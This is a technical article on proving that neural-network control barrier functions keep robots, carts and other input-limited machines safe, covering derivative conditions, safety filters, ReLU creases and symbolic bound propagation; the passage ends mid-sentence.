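# Verifying neural control barrier functions by propagating symbolic bounds on their derivatives

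## Control barrier functions and the networks that represent them

A control barrier function is a function of a machine's state that defines a set of states the machine can always stay inside, even though its motors and brakes have limited force. Engineers use such functions to keep robots, cars and aircraft from colliding or tipping over while another program controls them. More recently, researchers have begun to represent these functions with neural networks, which can describe safe sets too irregular for a formula written by hand. Training on examples does not guarantee that the machine can always stay inside the network's set, so a proof must cover every state, including those absent from the training data. The proof depends on the network's time derivative, the rate at which its output changes as the machine moves.

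### A cart that has to stop before a wall

A cart rolls toward a wall. Its state consists of its distance d to the wall and its speed v toward it. The control input u is the acceleration toward the wall, which the motor and brakes can set anywhere between −a and a. The dynamics are therefore ḋ = −v and v̇ = u.

The cart is a small example of a control-affine system, the class that most work on neural barrier functions assumes. Such a system has the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, f(x) is the motion without any input, and g(x)u is what the input u adds. The input enters linearly, but f and g can be nonlinear in x. For the cart, f(x) = (−v, 0) and g(x) = (0, 1). Each input has a lower and an upper limit, and these limits define the input box. Some machines fall outside this class. In *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, Serlin and colleagues (2023) used an F-16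 model that is not control-affine in the throttle, so they assigned the throttle to a separate simple controller and kept the three remaining inputs.

The user's safe set contains the states the user considers acceptable. For the cart, this is d ≥ 0, meaning that the cart has not gone through the wall. A controller cannot always keep the cart in that set, even if it starts there. At speed v, the cart needs a distance of at least v²/(2a) to stop, where a is its maximum deceleration. With a = 5 m/s² and v = 10 m/s, that is 10 m. If the cart is only 4 m from the wall at that speed, it is still in the user's safe set, but it will hit the wall at about 7.7 m/s even if it brakes as hard as it can.

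The controller needs a smaller set that is forward invariant, meaning that from every state in the set some allowed control keeps the system there from then on. For a cart moving toward the wall, the largest such set is d ≥ v²/(2a). *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) similarly distinguishes an "allowable set" from a safe set inside it. The safe set must be strictly smaller whenever the allowable set cannot be made forward invariant because of limited inputs or the structure of the dynamics.

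Adaptive cruise control, which slows a car behind a slower one, raises the same problem. A common rule sets the minimum following distance to the car's own speed multiplied by a fixed headway time. If the lead car holds a constant speed, the following car can keep this distance only while the closing speed stays below the headway time multiplied by the maximum deceleration. Above that, the gap shrinks faster than braking can reduce the required distance. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) describes the usual fix, which increases the required distance by the amount the gap shrinks while the following car brakes fully to match the lead car's speed. The appendix of *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) treats the harsher case in which the lead car brakes with maximum force and the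 following car's best response is to do the same.

### The barrier function and its derivative condition

A barrier function φ turns such a set into a single number per state. The states with φ(x) ≤ 0 are the ones meant to be safe and possible to stay in, and the boundary is where φ(x) = 0. (Ames and colleagues use the opposite sign, h(x) ≥ 0 for safe states; φ = −h translates.) For the cart moving toward the wall,

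φ(d, v) = v²/2a − d,

which is the stopping distance minus the room available. When the cart is moving away from the wall, φ = −d.

As the system moves, φ changes at the rate φ̇(x,u) = ∇φ(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u), the gradient of φ multiplied by the velocity of the state. The derivative condition asks that at each state checked, some allowed u gives

φ̇(x,u) + αφ(x) ≤ 0, with α ≥ 0.

On the boundary, φ is zero, so the condition requires that some allowed control keep φ from rising. Inside the set, φ is negative and may rise, but no faster than α times its distance from zero. A controller that always picks a control that meets the condition keeps φ(t) at or below φ(0)e^(−αt), so if φ starts at or below zero, it never becomes positive.

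The cart's function satisfies the condition because full braking, u = −a, makes its derivative, φ̇ = (v/a)u + v, exactly zero. The remaining distance and the stopping distance then shrink at the same rate. The simpler function φ = −d fails because its derivative is v, which is positive for any approaching cart and does not contain u. Control engineers call this a problem of high relative degree, because the input affects the distance only through the speed.

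The standard way to handle high relative degree is to include the speed in the function, for example φ = v − kd for some positive k. With a = 5 and k = 1 per second, the lowest achievable derivative of φ is v − 5, so the condition fails on the boundary at every speed above 5 m/s. More generally, So and colleagues point out that if this system's speed has no upper limit, the only valid choice is k = 0, which forbids the cart to approach the wall. If the input had no limits, every positive k would satisfy the condition, because a large enough u could always outweigh the other terms. They add that much published work leaves out the input limits.

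Ames and colleagues trace the underlying theorem to Nagumo, who in the 1940s gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a system without inputs to stay in a set, stated only in terms of the derivative on the boundary. Their version for controlled systems requires the derivative condition to hold throughout the region of interest. It also requires a continuously differentiable φ whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, and a controller that varies with the state at a bounded rate (a Lipschitz controller), so that the motion is well defined. The gradient requirement excludes cases like φ = x³ for a point moving along a line at speed 1. At x = 0 the derivative 3x²ẋ is zero, so the boundary condition holds, but the point still leaves the set.

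The constant α lets the controller move the system closer to the boundary of the set. Some earlier methods required φ̇ ≤ 0 everywhere, which also makes every smaller level set invariant. Under that rule, a cart with 20 m to spare could never use any of it. With α > 0, the cart may use its margin, but more slowly as the margin shrinks. If the condition also holds outside the set, the system will drift back after noise or a modelling error pushes it out.

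### Safety filters

Most of the practical interest in barrier functions comes from their use at run time. A driver, a planning program or a learned policy proposes a control u₀, and a safety filter replaces it with the closest control that satisfies the condition:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over the allowed u, subject to ∇φ(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u) + αφ(x) ≤ 0.

The constraint is linear in u because u enters the dynamics linearly, so the problem is a quadratic program small enough to solve at every control step. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gave conditions under which the program's solution is Lipschitz in the state, as the theorem requires.

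For the cart with a = 5 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the constraint becomes u ≤ −5 + (5/v)(d − v²/10). Suppose the cart travels at 10 m/s and the planner, which need not take the wall into account, proposes to coast, u₀ = 0. At 20 m from the wall the limit is 0, so the filter leaves the proposal unchanged. The filter brakes at 2 m/s² at 16 m, 4 m/s² at 12 m, and the full 5 m/s² at 10 m.

*Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Liu and Dolan, 2022) uses a filter that acts only on the boundary and leaves the proposed control unchanged elsewhere. This interferes less, but the filter switches on abruptly, and a digital controller may cross the boundary between state readings, so the paper's simulations apply the constraint one time step early.

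The filter's reliability depends on φ. If the machine reaches a state where no allowed control satisfies the constraint, the quadratic program has no solution. Liu and colleagues call this saturation. They add a slack variable so that the program still returns a control, but note that safety is then no longer guaranteed. The guarantee therefore requires a proof that such states do not occur, and that proof also depends on f and g describing the real machine accurately.

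### From polynomials to ReLU networks

High-school physics is enough to derive φ for the cart, but finding it for a larger machine takes a search. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible invariant set on a grid of states, but So and colleagues put its practical limit at about five state dimensions. Another established method assumes φ is a polynomial and checks the conditions by sum-of-squares programming, which proves a polynomial non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares. This method generally requires polynomial dynamics too, and a careful choice of which monomials to include, as Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*.

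A hand-designed barrier function can perform poorly if its form is wrong. Liu and colleagues balanced a pendulum on a quadcopter, a system with ten state dimensions and four inputs, and compared a neural barrier function with a hand-designed one whose parameters they tuned on the same objective. The neural function met the condition at 99.00% of sampled boundary states and the hand-designed one at 78.68%. The hand-designed function allowed too much angular speed when the angles were small, and no setting of its few parameters could fix that. This is only one comparison on one system, but it illustrates why people wanted a more flexible family of functions.

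φ is usually a feedforward network. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix Wᵢ and adds a vector bᵢ. Every layer except the last then applies an activation function to each entry, and the last layer returns the number φ(x). In a ReLU network the activation is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron is on when its input z is positive and off when z is negative. While the pattern of on and off neurons stays fixed, φ is linear in x, so its graph consists of flat pieces joined along creases.

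The chain rule gives the gradient as a product,

∇φ = W₁ᵀD₁W₂ᵀD₂ ⋯ W_Lᵀ,

where L is the number of layers and each Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for every neuron that is on and 0 for every neuron that is off. The gradient is constant on a flat piece and jumps at a crease. At the crease itself it does not exist.

A network with four hidden neurons can serve the cart. Take a = 5 m/s², speeds up to 10 m/s, and

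φ = ReLU(v) + ReLU(v − 5) + ReLU(−d) − ReLU(d).

The last two terms add up to −d. The slope of φ in v is 1 for speeds between 0 and 5 and 2 for speeds between 5 and 10. Full braking gives φ̇ = v − 5 × slope, which is never positive for speeds from 0 to 10, so the network is a valid barrier function. It is more conservative than the exact formula, requiring 15 m of room at 10 m/s when 10 m is enough.

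Checking the barrier condition only where the gradient exists can miss failures at creases. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two state variables, ẋ₁ = x₁ + u and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂, no limit on u, and the diamond-shaped set φ = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1 ≤ 0. Wherever the gradient exists, u affects φ, so some u satisfies the condition. Yet the set is not invariant, because once x₂ exceeds 1/5, it grows until the state leaves. The failure occurs at the top corner, (0, 1). The condition requires u to be about −5 or lower just to the right of the corner and about 5 or higher just to the left, so no single control satisfies both. At the cart's crease, by contrast, full braking satisfies the condition for both slopes. The theorem of Ames and colleagues assumes a differentiable φ, so it does not apply directly to ReLU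 networks. Zhang and colleagues prove an exact replacement that treats the creases separately.

### Training on samples

Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, survey the many ways to train such functions. The common recipe turns each requirement into a penalty that is zero when the requirement holds at a sampled state and grows with the size of the violation. So and colleagues write out three such penalties, with [·]₊ meaning max(0, ·):

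- [ε − φ(x)]₊ at samples from the unsafe region, for a small ε > 0, so that φ is positive there;
- [φ(x)]₊ at samples believed safe, so that φ is at most zero there;
- [φ̇(x,u) + αφ(x)]₊ at samples throughout the state space, with u taken from some controller.

The optimiser adjusts the weights to shrink the sum. Without the second penalty, φ can be positive at every state, and therefore useless, yet still have zero loss on the samples. To include the penalty, the designer must decide beforehand which states are safe, which is close to the problem the network is supposed to solve. If the designer labels too many states safe, no valid function fits the labels, and if they label too few, the learned set tends to be small.

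Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*, got their labels from simulation. They ran random ten-second trajectories past an obstacle, discarded runs that lasted less than five seconds, and dropped the last five seconds of the others, because shortly before a crash it may already be unavoidable. For a simple car model with three state dimensions, this gave 4.5 million state-control pairs, 2.5 million of them labelled safe. A safe label means that the car survived a few seconds of random driving, which is weaker than being able to stay safe indefinitely. For the derivative penalty, they searched for the best control at each sample and used only samples with |φ| < 0.1, close to the current boundary.

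So et al. avoid the labels. They fix a controller, simulate it from many states, record the safety constraint's worst value in each run, and train the network to predict that value. For the cart under full braking, the worst value of −d is v²/2a − d, the same barrier function as before. They prove that the exact worst-value function satisfies the derivative condition for any controller. The network only approximates this function, so the proof does not cover the network.

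Liu and colleagues alternate between a "critic", which searches the boundary for states where even the best control lets φ rise, and a "learner", which changes the network's weights to correct those failures.

### What a low loss leaves open

A sound verifier never accepts a false claim, so if it reports that the derivative condition holds, it holds. A complete verifier decides every claim, given enough time. Many practical tools are sound but incomplete. As Hu and colleagues explain, a failure from such a tool may mean only that its bounds were too loose, whereas a failure from a sound and complete verifier means that a violating state exists. In testing, one sample that violates the condition refutes the claim, but the claim can be false even if every sample passes, so a test that accepts it on that basis is unsound.

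The cart's network shows how easily this happens. Suppose training places the second crease at 5.8 m/s instead of 5, giving ReLU(v) + ReLU(v − 5.8) − d, and the training samples have whole-number speeds from 0 to 10. At 5 m/s the slope is 1 and full braking gives φ̇ = 0. At 6 m/s the slope is 2 and full braking gives φ̇ = −4. The other samples also satisfy the condition, so the derivative loss is zero. But between 5 and 5.8 m/s the condition fails everywhere on the boundary. At 5.5 m/s, for example, the lowest achievable φ̇ is +0.5. A cart on the boundary at that speed could still stop in time, since it needs about 3 m and has 5.5 m, but the filter would find no allowed control and its guarantee would no longer hold. On a machine with a smaller stopping margin, the same error could cause a collision.

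Smaller gaps between samples help, but the number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Spread evenly over three dimensions, the car model's 4.5 million samples would give about 165 values along each. Hu and colleagues had 1.2 million samples for a flying robot with six state dimensions, or about ten values per dimension. That is one every 40 cm across a space 4 m wide that holds an obstacle 1 m wide. And because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the creases between its flat pieces, a good value at one sample is little evidence of a good value at a neighbour on another piece.

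In Liu and colleagues' quadcopter experiments, the test loss fell to about zero for all five random seeds, but 1% of sampled boundary states still failed in the network they selected. When they gave the critic more samples and computing time than it had during training, it found a state where even the best control let φ rise at a rate of 15.19, compared with an average of 1.75 at the failing samples. The search may have missed worse states. The networks trained by So and colleagues performed well in simulation and on real drones, but the researchers write that they cannot claim any safety guarantee without verifying the derivative condition.

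## Stating what has to be proved when the control input is bounded

A proof that a trained network is a valid barrier function must establish both the derivative condition and containment, meaning that every state with φ(x) ≤ 0 lies in the user's safe set. Neither condition implies the other. For the cart, φ = −d satisfies containment but fails the derivative condition. The function φ = v²/2a − d − 3 satisfies the derivative condition, because full braking keeps it from rising, but fails containment, because the cart can come to rest 3 m beyond the wall with φ ≤ 0.

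Zhang et al. and Vertovec et al. both define the verification problem as this pair of claims. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue et al., 2025) studies systems without a control input and also requires that the set include the system's starting states. Without this requirement, a network that outputs 1 everywhere would pass, because no state would satisfy φ ≤ 0 and there would be nothing to check.

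Containment is the easier part to prove. The user specifies the unsafe states in advance, and the verifier has to show that φ is positive at all of them. This depends only on the network's output, so existing tools for neural networks can check it.

The proof must also show either that φ is positive beyond the modelled range of states or that the system cannot leave that range. The cart's four-neuron network satisfies the derivative condition at speeds up to 10 m/s. But a cart with plenty of room could accelerate beyond 10 m/s, and on the boundary at 11 m/s, φ rises at a rate of 1 even under full braking. In Vertovec and colleagues' cart-pole benchmark, a pole balanced on a moving cart, the safe set restricts only the cart's position, and the model stops at a pole angle of 30°. Their formula covers only states within the model, so a full safety argument also has to show that the pole cannot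 tip past 30° from inside the set.

### Repairing containment with a constant

If containment fails, adding a positive constant C to the network's output may repair it. This shrinks the set from φ ≤ 0 to φ ≤ −C, and a large enough C removes every unsafe state. But if φ takes its lowest value at an unsafe state, removing every unsafe state leaves the set empty. Hu and colleagues cite this repair as their reason for assuming containment and concentrating on the derivative condition.

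The constant leaves the gradient unchanged but moves the boundary to other states, where the controller may be too weak. Consider a boat with a top speed of 2 m/s on a river. The current runs at 3 m/s up to the 90 m mark, then slows evenly to 1 m/s at the 100 m mark. If x is the boat's position downstream, φ = x − 100 satisfies the derivative condition on its boundary, because the boat can outrun the current at 100 m. Suppose the user's safe set ends at 90 m. Adding C = 10 restores containment, but at 90 m the current carries the boat downstream at 1 m/s even at full power. A larger C does not help, because the current is just as fast further upstream.

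The verifier therefore has to check the derivative condition after the shift. Even a proof that covered the whole original set would not generally hold for the shifted function. At states where φ = −C, the original condition lets φ rise at a rate of up to αC, while the shifted function must not rise there. The two requirements are the same only when α = 0.

### Why this is harder than checking robustness

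Much of the work on verifying neural networks concerns robustness. A typical task is to prove that an image classifier gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given one. The verifier knows the set of inputs, and the claim concerns only the network's output. On the boundary of a barrier function, the claim is instead

max over x with φ(x) = 0 of [ min over allowed u of ∇φ(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u) + αφ(x) ] ≤ 0.

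This expression contains the network's gradient, which can vary widely within a small box of states because of the creases. The gradient multiplies f and g, which also vary over these states and may be nonlinear, so tight bounds on each factor do not guarantee a tight bound on the product.

The set of states is also harder to handle because the network defines it, and the surface φ = 0 usually has no convenient formula. The verifier has to find small regions that together contain the surface, and if it misses any part, the proof is incomplete.

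The control input also complicates verification because a robustness claim has the form "for every input", while the derivative condition has the form "for every state, some control", and the control can differ from state to state. Some earlier methods avoid this by choosing a controller in advance and checking the condition only for that controller. A successful check proves safety under that controller, but a failed one does not show that φ is invalid. For the cart with a = 5 m/s² and the exact barrier function, a controller that brakes at only 3 m/s² gives φ̇ = 0.4v, which is positive, although full braking would give zero. Zhang et al. and Hu et al. both object to fixing the controller for this reason.

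### The best control at a single state

At a single state, finding the best control is easy. Let gⱼ(x) be the j-th column of g(x), and call cⱼ(x) = ∇φ(x)ᵀgⱼ(x) the control coefficient of input uⱼ. It measures how strongly that input affects φ. The derivative is then

φ̇ = ∇φᵀf + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₘuₘ.

Each input appears in one term only, and its limits ℓⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ hⱼ do not depend on the other inputs, so the controller can minimise each term separately. If cⱼ is positive, the best choice is the lower limit ℓⱼ. If cⱼ is negative, it is the upper limit hⱼ. If cⱼ is zero, the input makes no difference. Adding the terms gives

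min over u of φ̇ = ∇φᵀf + Σⱼ [ max(cⱼ, 0)ℓⱼ + min(cⱼ, 0)hⱼ ].

Hu and colleagues state this as Proposition 1. The best control is always a corner of the input box, and the signs of the coefficients determine which one. Earlier methods evaluated φ̇ at all 2ᵐ corners of a box with m inputs, which requires 16 evaluations for a quadcopter's four inputs and 1,024 for a machine with ten.

When the limits are symmetric, with each uⱼ between −aⱼ and aⱼ, the derivative condition becomes

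∇φᵀf + αφ ≤ Σⱼ aⱼ|cⱼ|.

On the boundary, the left side is the rate at which φ would rise without any input, and the right side is the most that the inputs can subtract from it. If the inputs had no limits, the condition could fail only at states where every coefficient is zero, which is the simpler test that Zhang and colleagues quote for smooth barrier functions. With limits, the condition can also fail where the coefficients are small but nonzero.

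The formula holds only if the allowed controls form a box. Zhang and colleagues allow any linear constraints on the input, which could include a cap on the combined thrust of several motors. If the allowed set is bounded, the best control is still one of its corners, but each input can no longer be chosen separately, so finding the corner takes a small linear program.

### The cost of fixing one control per region

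A verifier works on whole regions, and a control coefficient may change sign within one. Hu and colleagues choose one corner of the input box for each region and use it throughout. This is sound because if that control satisfies the condition everywhere in the region, every state there has a control that works. Fixing the control also removes the minimum over u from the expression the verifier has to bound. But there may be no single control that works throughout the region, even if every state has one that works.

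Suppose φ̇ = xu, with x and u both between −1 and 1, and ignore the αφ term. The best control gives φ̇ = −|x|, so the true worst case is 0, at x = 0. If the verifier fixes u = 1 or u = −1 over the whole region, the worst case is 1, at x = 1 or x = −1 respectively, so it fails to prove a true claim. Splitting the region at x = 0 lets the verifier use u = 1 on the left half and u = −1 on the right, which gives a worst case of 0 in both.

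Fixing u = 0 would also have given 0 here, but it doesn't always give the true worst case. If φ̇ = xu + 0.5|x|, the true worst case is still 0, while fixing u = 0 gives 0.5.

A verifier that splits regions at their midpoints will usually not split exactly where the sign changes. For example, if φ̇ = xu − 0.1 with x between −1 and 2, the first split is at 0.5, and repeatedly halving the piece that contains zero puts the next three at −0.25, 0.125 and −0.0625. In the piece from −0.0625 to 0.125, u = −1 gives a worst case of 0.0625 − 0.1, which is negative, so four splits are enough. Without the margin of 0.1, the piece containing zero would always have a slightly positive worst case, and the verifier would never finish.

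The same thing happens in a small network that Hu and colleagues use as an illustration. A point mass has position x₁, speed x₂ and an acceleration u between −1 and 1, and the barrier function is

φ = ReLU(√2x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(√2x₁ − x₂) − 0.05.

At position 0, the boundary lies at speeds of −0.05 and 0.05. At the negative speed, u = 1 works, giving φ̇ ≈ −1.07, while u = −1 gives φ̇ ≈ +0.93. At the positive speed, u = −1 works instead. Neither control works throughout a box containing both states, so Hu and colleagues split the box at speed zero and use opposite controls in the two halves.

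### An apparent error in a published bound

The preprint by Vertovec and colleagues appears to contain an error in its treatment of the control term. Their method computes bounds on each control coefficient over a region and then needs a bound on what the best control can achieve. Translated from their B to φ, the verifier knows that c lies between c_low and c_high, and it needs an upper limit on the minimum of cu. The printed formula, equation 13, replaces c with c_high and takes the smaller of c_high·ℓ and c_high·h. (Since B = −φ, this is the lower bound of the coefficient in their notation.)

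The inequality is false in general. Let u range from −1 to 1, and let the bounds on c be −1 and 1. The formula gives −1, but at a state where c = 0, the control has no effect and the true minimum is 0. If the remaining terms of the derivative condition add up to 0.5 there, the condition fails by 0.5, but the formula makes the total −0.5 and the verifier would accept it. The same error can occur when c does not change sign. If c lies between 0.5 and 1, the true minimum at c = 0.5 is −0.5, but the formula still gives −1.

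When the input box contains zero, the smaller of c_low·ℓ and c_high·h is a correct upper limit. It uses one bound on the coefficient at each corner. With coefficient bounds of −1 and 1, the limit is 1, which is the same loss as fixing a corner in the example above.

The paper's soundness proof takes the printed inequality as given. Both benchmarks with a control input, the cart-pole and a two-dimensional system, have input limits symmetric about zero, so the error would affect them but not the others. The formulas also seem to contain a slip of notation, multiplying α by the coefficients of the gradient bound instead of those of the output bound, so the text may not match the program that produced the results. If the program pairs each limit with the right bound, the results still hold. Anyone relying on the two benchmarks would need to check this in the code.

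### Checking the boundary or the whole set

Hu and colleagues check the derivative condition at the boundary, while Vertovec and colleagues check it throughout the set. Checking at the boundary takes less computation because it involves fewer regions. With 20 regions per dimension, a six-dimensional state space has 64 million regions, and a flat surface parallel to the grid would cross only 3.2 million of them.

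On the boundary, α has no effect because φ = 0, but the verifier covers the boundary with boxes that also contain nearby states. A larger α makes the condition easier to satisfy just inside the set, where φ is negative, and harder to satisfy just outside, where φ is positive. Hu and colleagues report results for α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and the verified rate for the same network differs between them.

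This check can fail even on a valid barrier function, such as the cart's exact one. Full braking gives φ̇ = 0 at every speed, so the function is valid but has no margin. At 10 m/s and 9.9 m from the wall, the cart is just outside the set, with φ = 0.1. With α = 0.5, the lowest achievable value of φ̇ + αφ is 0.05, and the check fails. Smaller boxes do not help, because every box that crosses the boundary contains some states outside the set. The verifier can avoid the failure by setting α = 0, or by ignoring states where φ is positive, as Vertovec and colleagues do. Hu and colleagues include α because it helps the system return if it leaves the set between control steps.

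When the condition is checked over the whole set, whether a function passes can depend on α. The boat's function φ = x − 100 satisfies the boundary condition for any α. At the 90 m mark, however, the current is still 1 m/s faster than the boat and φ = −10, so the condition there is 1 − 10α ≤ 0. The function can therefore satisfy the condition throughout the set only if α is at least 0.1 per second.

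This matters for the safety filter, which normally imposes the constraint at every state. If the boat's filter uses α = 0.05, no allowed control satisfies the constraint at 90 m, even though the boat is in no danger of passing the 100 m mark. A proof for the boundary alone therefore does not guarantee that the usual filter always has a solution, though it does support a filter that acts only on the boundary, like the one Liu and colleagues use. A proof for the whole set supports the usual filter if the filter uses the same α as the proof or a larger one.

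A single constant may work poorly if the condition is checked on both sides of the boundary, because a larger constant loosens the condition inside the set but tightens it outside. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026) requires the condition at every state in its domain and replaces the constant with an increasing function of the barrier value. It proves that two slopes are enough, given mild limits on the function's slope near zero, so the function can be steep inside the set and shallow outside.

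### When the gradient vanishes

The boundary check passes at any state where ∇φ is zero, however the system is moving, as with the earlier example of φ = x³ and a point moving at speed 1. Checking a region with some thickness reveals the failure, because near zero φ̇ + αφ = 3x² + αx³, which is positive on both sides of the boundary for any α. A whole-set check of a smooth function also keeps φ negative along every trajectory that starts with φ < 0, even if the gradient vanishes on the boundary, because φ stays at or below φ(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. A trajectory that starts exactly on the boundary has no such guarantee.

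A ReLU network can be constant over a whole linear piece, which makes its gradient zero there. For example, φ = ReLU(x − 1) defines the set x ≤ 1 and is zero everywhere in it. Its gradient is zero wherever x < 1, so the derivative condition holds there for any motion, even though a point moving right will leave the set. To exclude such cases, Ren and colleagues assume that φ is strictly negative in the interior of the set and zero only on its boundary. They also assume that the set has no thin parts without an interior. Training is unlikely to produce a piece where the output is exactly zero, but a verifier that relies on the assumption has not proved it. For ReLU(x − 1), checking the interval from 0.9 to 1.1 would reveal the failure, because it includes states with x > 1, where the slope is 1.

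### What happens at the creases

At a crease, *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* replaces the ordinary gradient with the Clarke generalised gradient, which is the set of all weighted averages of the gradients on the adjacent flat pieces. At the top corner of Zhang and colleagues' diamond, φ = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1, this set includes (0, 1), the midpoint of (1, 1) and (−1, 1). With that gradient, φ̇ is 5 for every u because u affects only x₁, so this test correctly rejects the diamond.

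Fixing one control per region made the earlier examples harder to verify, but it helps here. Suppose the verifier holds u fixed over a region and proves the inequality for every gradient that the neurons' on and off patterns could produce there. A system on a crease moves either into an adjacent piece or along the crease, and φ changes at the rate given by an adjacent piece's gradient. The proof covers all of those gradients with the same control, so φ cannot rise faster than the condition allows. It also covers their averages, because the inequality is linear in the gradient.

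Ren and colleagues criticise Hu and colleagues for treating the derivative of ReLU as a step function, which they say is not rigorous enough to prove invariance. The argument above holds whatever value the step function takes at zero, but it requires the bounds to include both 0 and 1 for any neuron whose input can be zero in the region.

That requirement is easy to break when a region ends exactly at a crease. A common rule counts a neuron as on if its input is zero or more throughout the region, and as off if its input is zero or less throughout. Vertovec and colleagues give this rule for ReLU networks, although their tests use tanh, which has no creases. In the diamond example, suppose u is limited to between −10 and 10, and we split a box around the top corner, with x₁ from −0.1 to 0.1 and x₂ from 0.9 to 1.1, at x₁ = 0. Under the rule, the only gradient in the right half is (1, 1), and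 u = −10 gives φ̇ ≤ −4.5. The only gradient in the left half is (−1, 1), and u = 10 gives φ̇ ≤ −4.3. Both halves pass, so the verifier accepts a set that the system can be forced to leave.

The verifier can close this gap by treating any neuron whose input can be exactly zero as undecided. Both halves of the box then include the gradient (0, 1), and no control passes in either half. A trained network's creases will rarely line up with a grid of boxes by chance, but some verifiers split regions by whether a neuron is on or off, and every such split puts a region's edge on a crease.

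The danger comes from switching the control at the crease. Ren and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about the set, checking the flat pieces along the boundary is necessary and sufficient when the system has no control input and its velocity varies with the state at a bounded rate. The creases then need no separate check, because the velocity is nearly the same on both sides.

Requiring one control to satisfy every adjacent piece can be too strict. For example, suppose a robot faces the corner of a wedge-shaped obstacle that approaches at 0.5 m/s, and the robot can move sideways at up to 1 m/s. In coordinates fixed to the obstacle, φ = x₂ − |x₁|, with ẋ₁ = u and ẋ₂ = 0.5. At the tip, the right-hand piece requires u ≥ 0.5 and the left-hand piece requires u ≤ −0.5. No single control satisfies both, but the robot can escape to either side. If it moves right at full speed, it enters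 the right-hand piece, where φ falls at 0.5 m/s. This case satisfies Zhang and colleagues' exact condition, which requires only that some control take the system into one adjacent piece, or keep it there, without φ rising.

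## Bounding the gradient of the network over a region

To check the derivative condition over a whole region, a verifier needs bounds on every entry of ∇φ. It computes them in two passes. The forward pass bounds each neuron's input, which shows whether the neuron is always on, always off or could be either. The backward pass uses this information to apply the chain rule from the network's output back to the state.

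### Bounding each neuron's input

The input to a first-layer neuron is a weighted sum of the state variables. To find its largest value over a box, the verifier sets each variable to whichever end of its interval makes the sum larger, and it finds the smallest value in the opposite way. Take a network with two state variables, both between −1 and 1, and two first-layer neurons with inputs

a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂.

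Both inputs range from −2 to 2, so each neuron is unstable, meaning it is on at some states in the box and off at others.

The second layer is harder, because its inputs pass through the first layer's ReLUs. Suppose one second-layer neuron has the input

z₁ = ReLU(a₁) + ReLU(a₂) − 3.5.

Interval arithmetic keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, so it does not track how the two ReLUs depend on each other. Each ReLU here lies between 0 and 2, which puts z₁ between −3.5 and 0.5, and the neuron looks unstable. But the two ReLUs cannot both reach 2, because the first does so only at x₂ = 1 and the second only at x₂ = −1.

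Linear bound propagation preserves it by replacing each ReLU with a pair of straight lines. If a neuron's input a lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the graph of ReLU lies below the line that joins its endpoints, (l, 0) and (u, u). It lies above any line through the origin with a slope s between 0 and 1. So

s·a ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ [u/(u − l)]·(a − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is 0.5a + 1. Substituting it for both ReLUs gives

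z₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 − 3.5 = x₁ − 1.5.

The x₂ terms cancel. The result is a symbolic bound because it is still a function of the state, and its largest value over the box is −0.5. The true maximum of z₁ is −1.5, so the bound is still loose, but it is tight enough to prove that the neuron is off throughout the box.

In a deeper network, the verifier works through the layers in order because it needs l and u for one layer before it can bound the next. If a ReLU enters a sum with a negative weight, an upper bound on the sum uses the ReLU's lower line. A neuron that is always on or always off needs no lines, since its output is exactly a or 0, respectively.

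*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, the best-known version of this method, to certify how far an input can move without changing a classifier's prediction. CROWN handles tanh, sigmoid and arctan as well as ReLU, and chooses the bounding lines separately for each neuron.

For ReLU, the choice is the lower slope s. In the example, s = 0 gives z₁ ≥ −3.5, which is exact, while s = 1 gives z₁ ≥ 2x₁ − 3.5, which falls to −5.5. Elsewhere a slope of 1 may be better, so later versions adjust the slopes by optimisation. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the current tool, α,β-CROWN, as a general-purpose bounding engine. It accepts a nonlinear function written as a graph of operations and returns certified bounds on it. (The α in its name has nothing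 to do with the α in the derivative condition.)

Smaller regions generally give tighter bounds. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) proves that CROWN's bounds for ReLU networks converge as the region shrinks, but notes that a smaller region does not always give a tighter bound. For example, if a neuron's input lies between l and u, a common rule sets the slope of the ReLU's linear lower bound to 1 if u is larger than −l, and to 0 otherwise. For inputs between −2 and 1.9, the slope is 0 and the lower bound on the neuron's output is 0. For inputs between −1 and 1.9, the slope is 1 and the lower bound drops to −1. A verifier can avoid loosening its bounds by keeping the larger region's bound whenever it is tighter.

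### Passing bounds back through the chain rule

The verifier works through the chain-rule product ∇φ = W₁ᵀD₁W₂ᵀD₂ ⋯ W_Lᵀ from right to left. It starts with W_Lᵀ, the gradient of φ with respect to the last hidden layer's outputs, which is constant. It then multiplies by each D and each transposed weight matrix in turn until it reaches the gradient with respect to the state.

In each D, a neuron that is always on contributes a factor of 1, and one that is always off contributes 0. An unstable neuron contributes the interval [0, 1]. Suppose the gradient entry that reaches a neuron lies between q_low and q_high, and the neuron's derivative lies between D_low and D_high, neither of them negative. Their product then has

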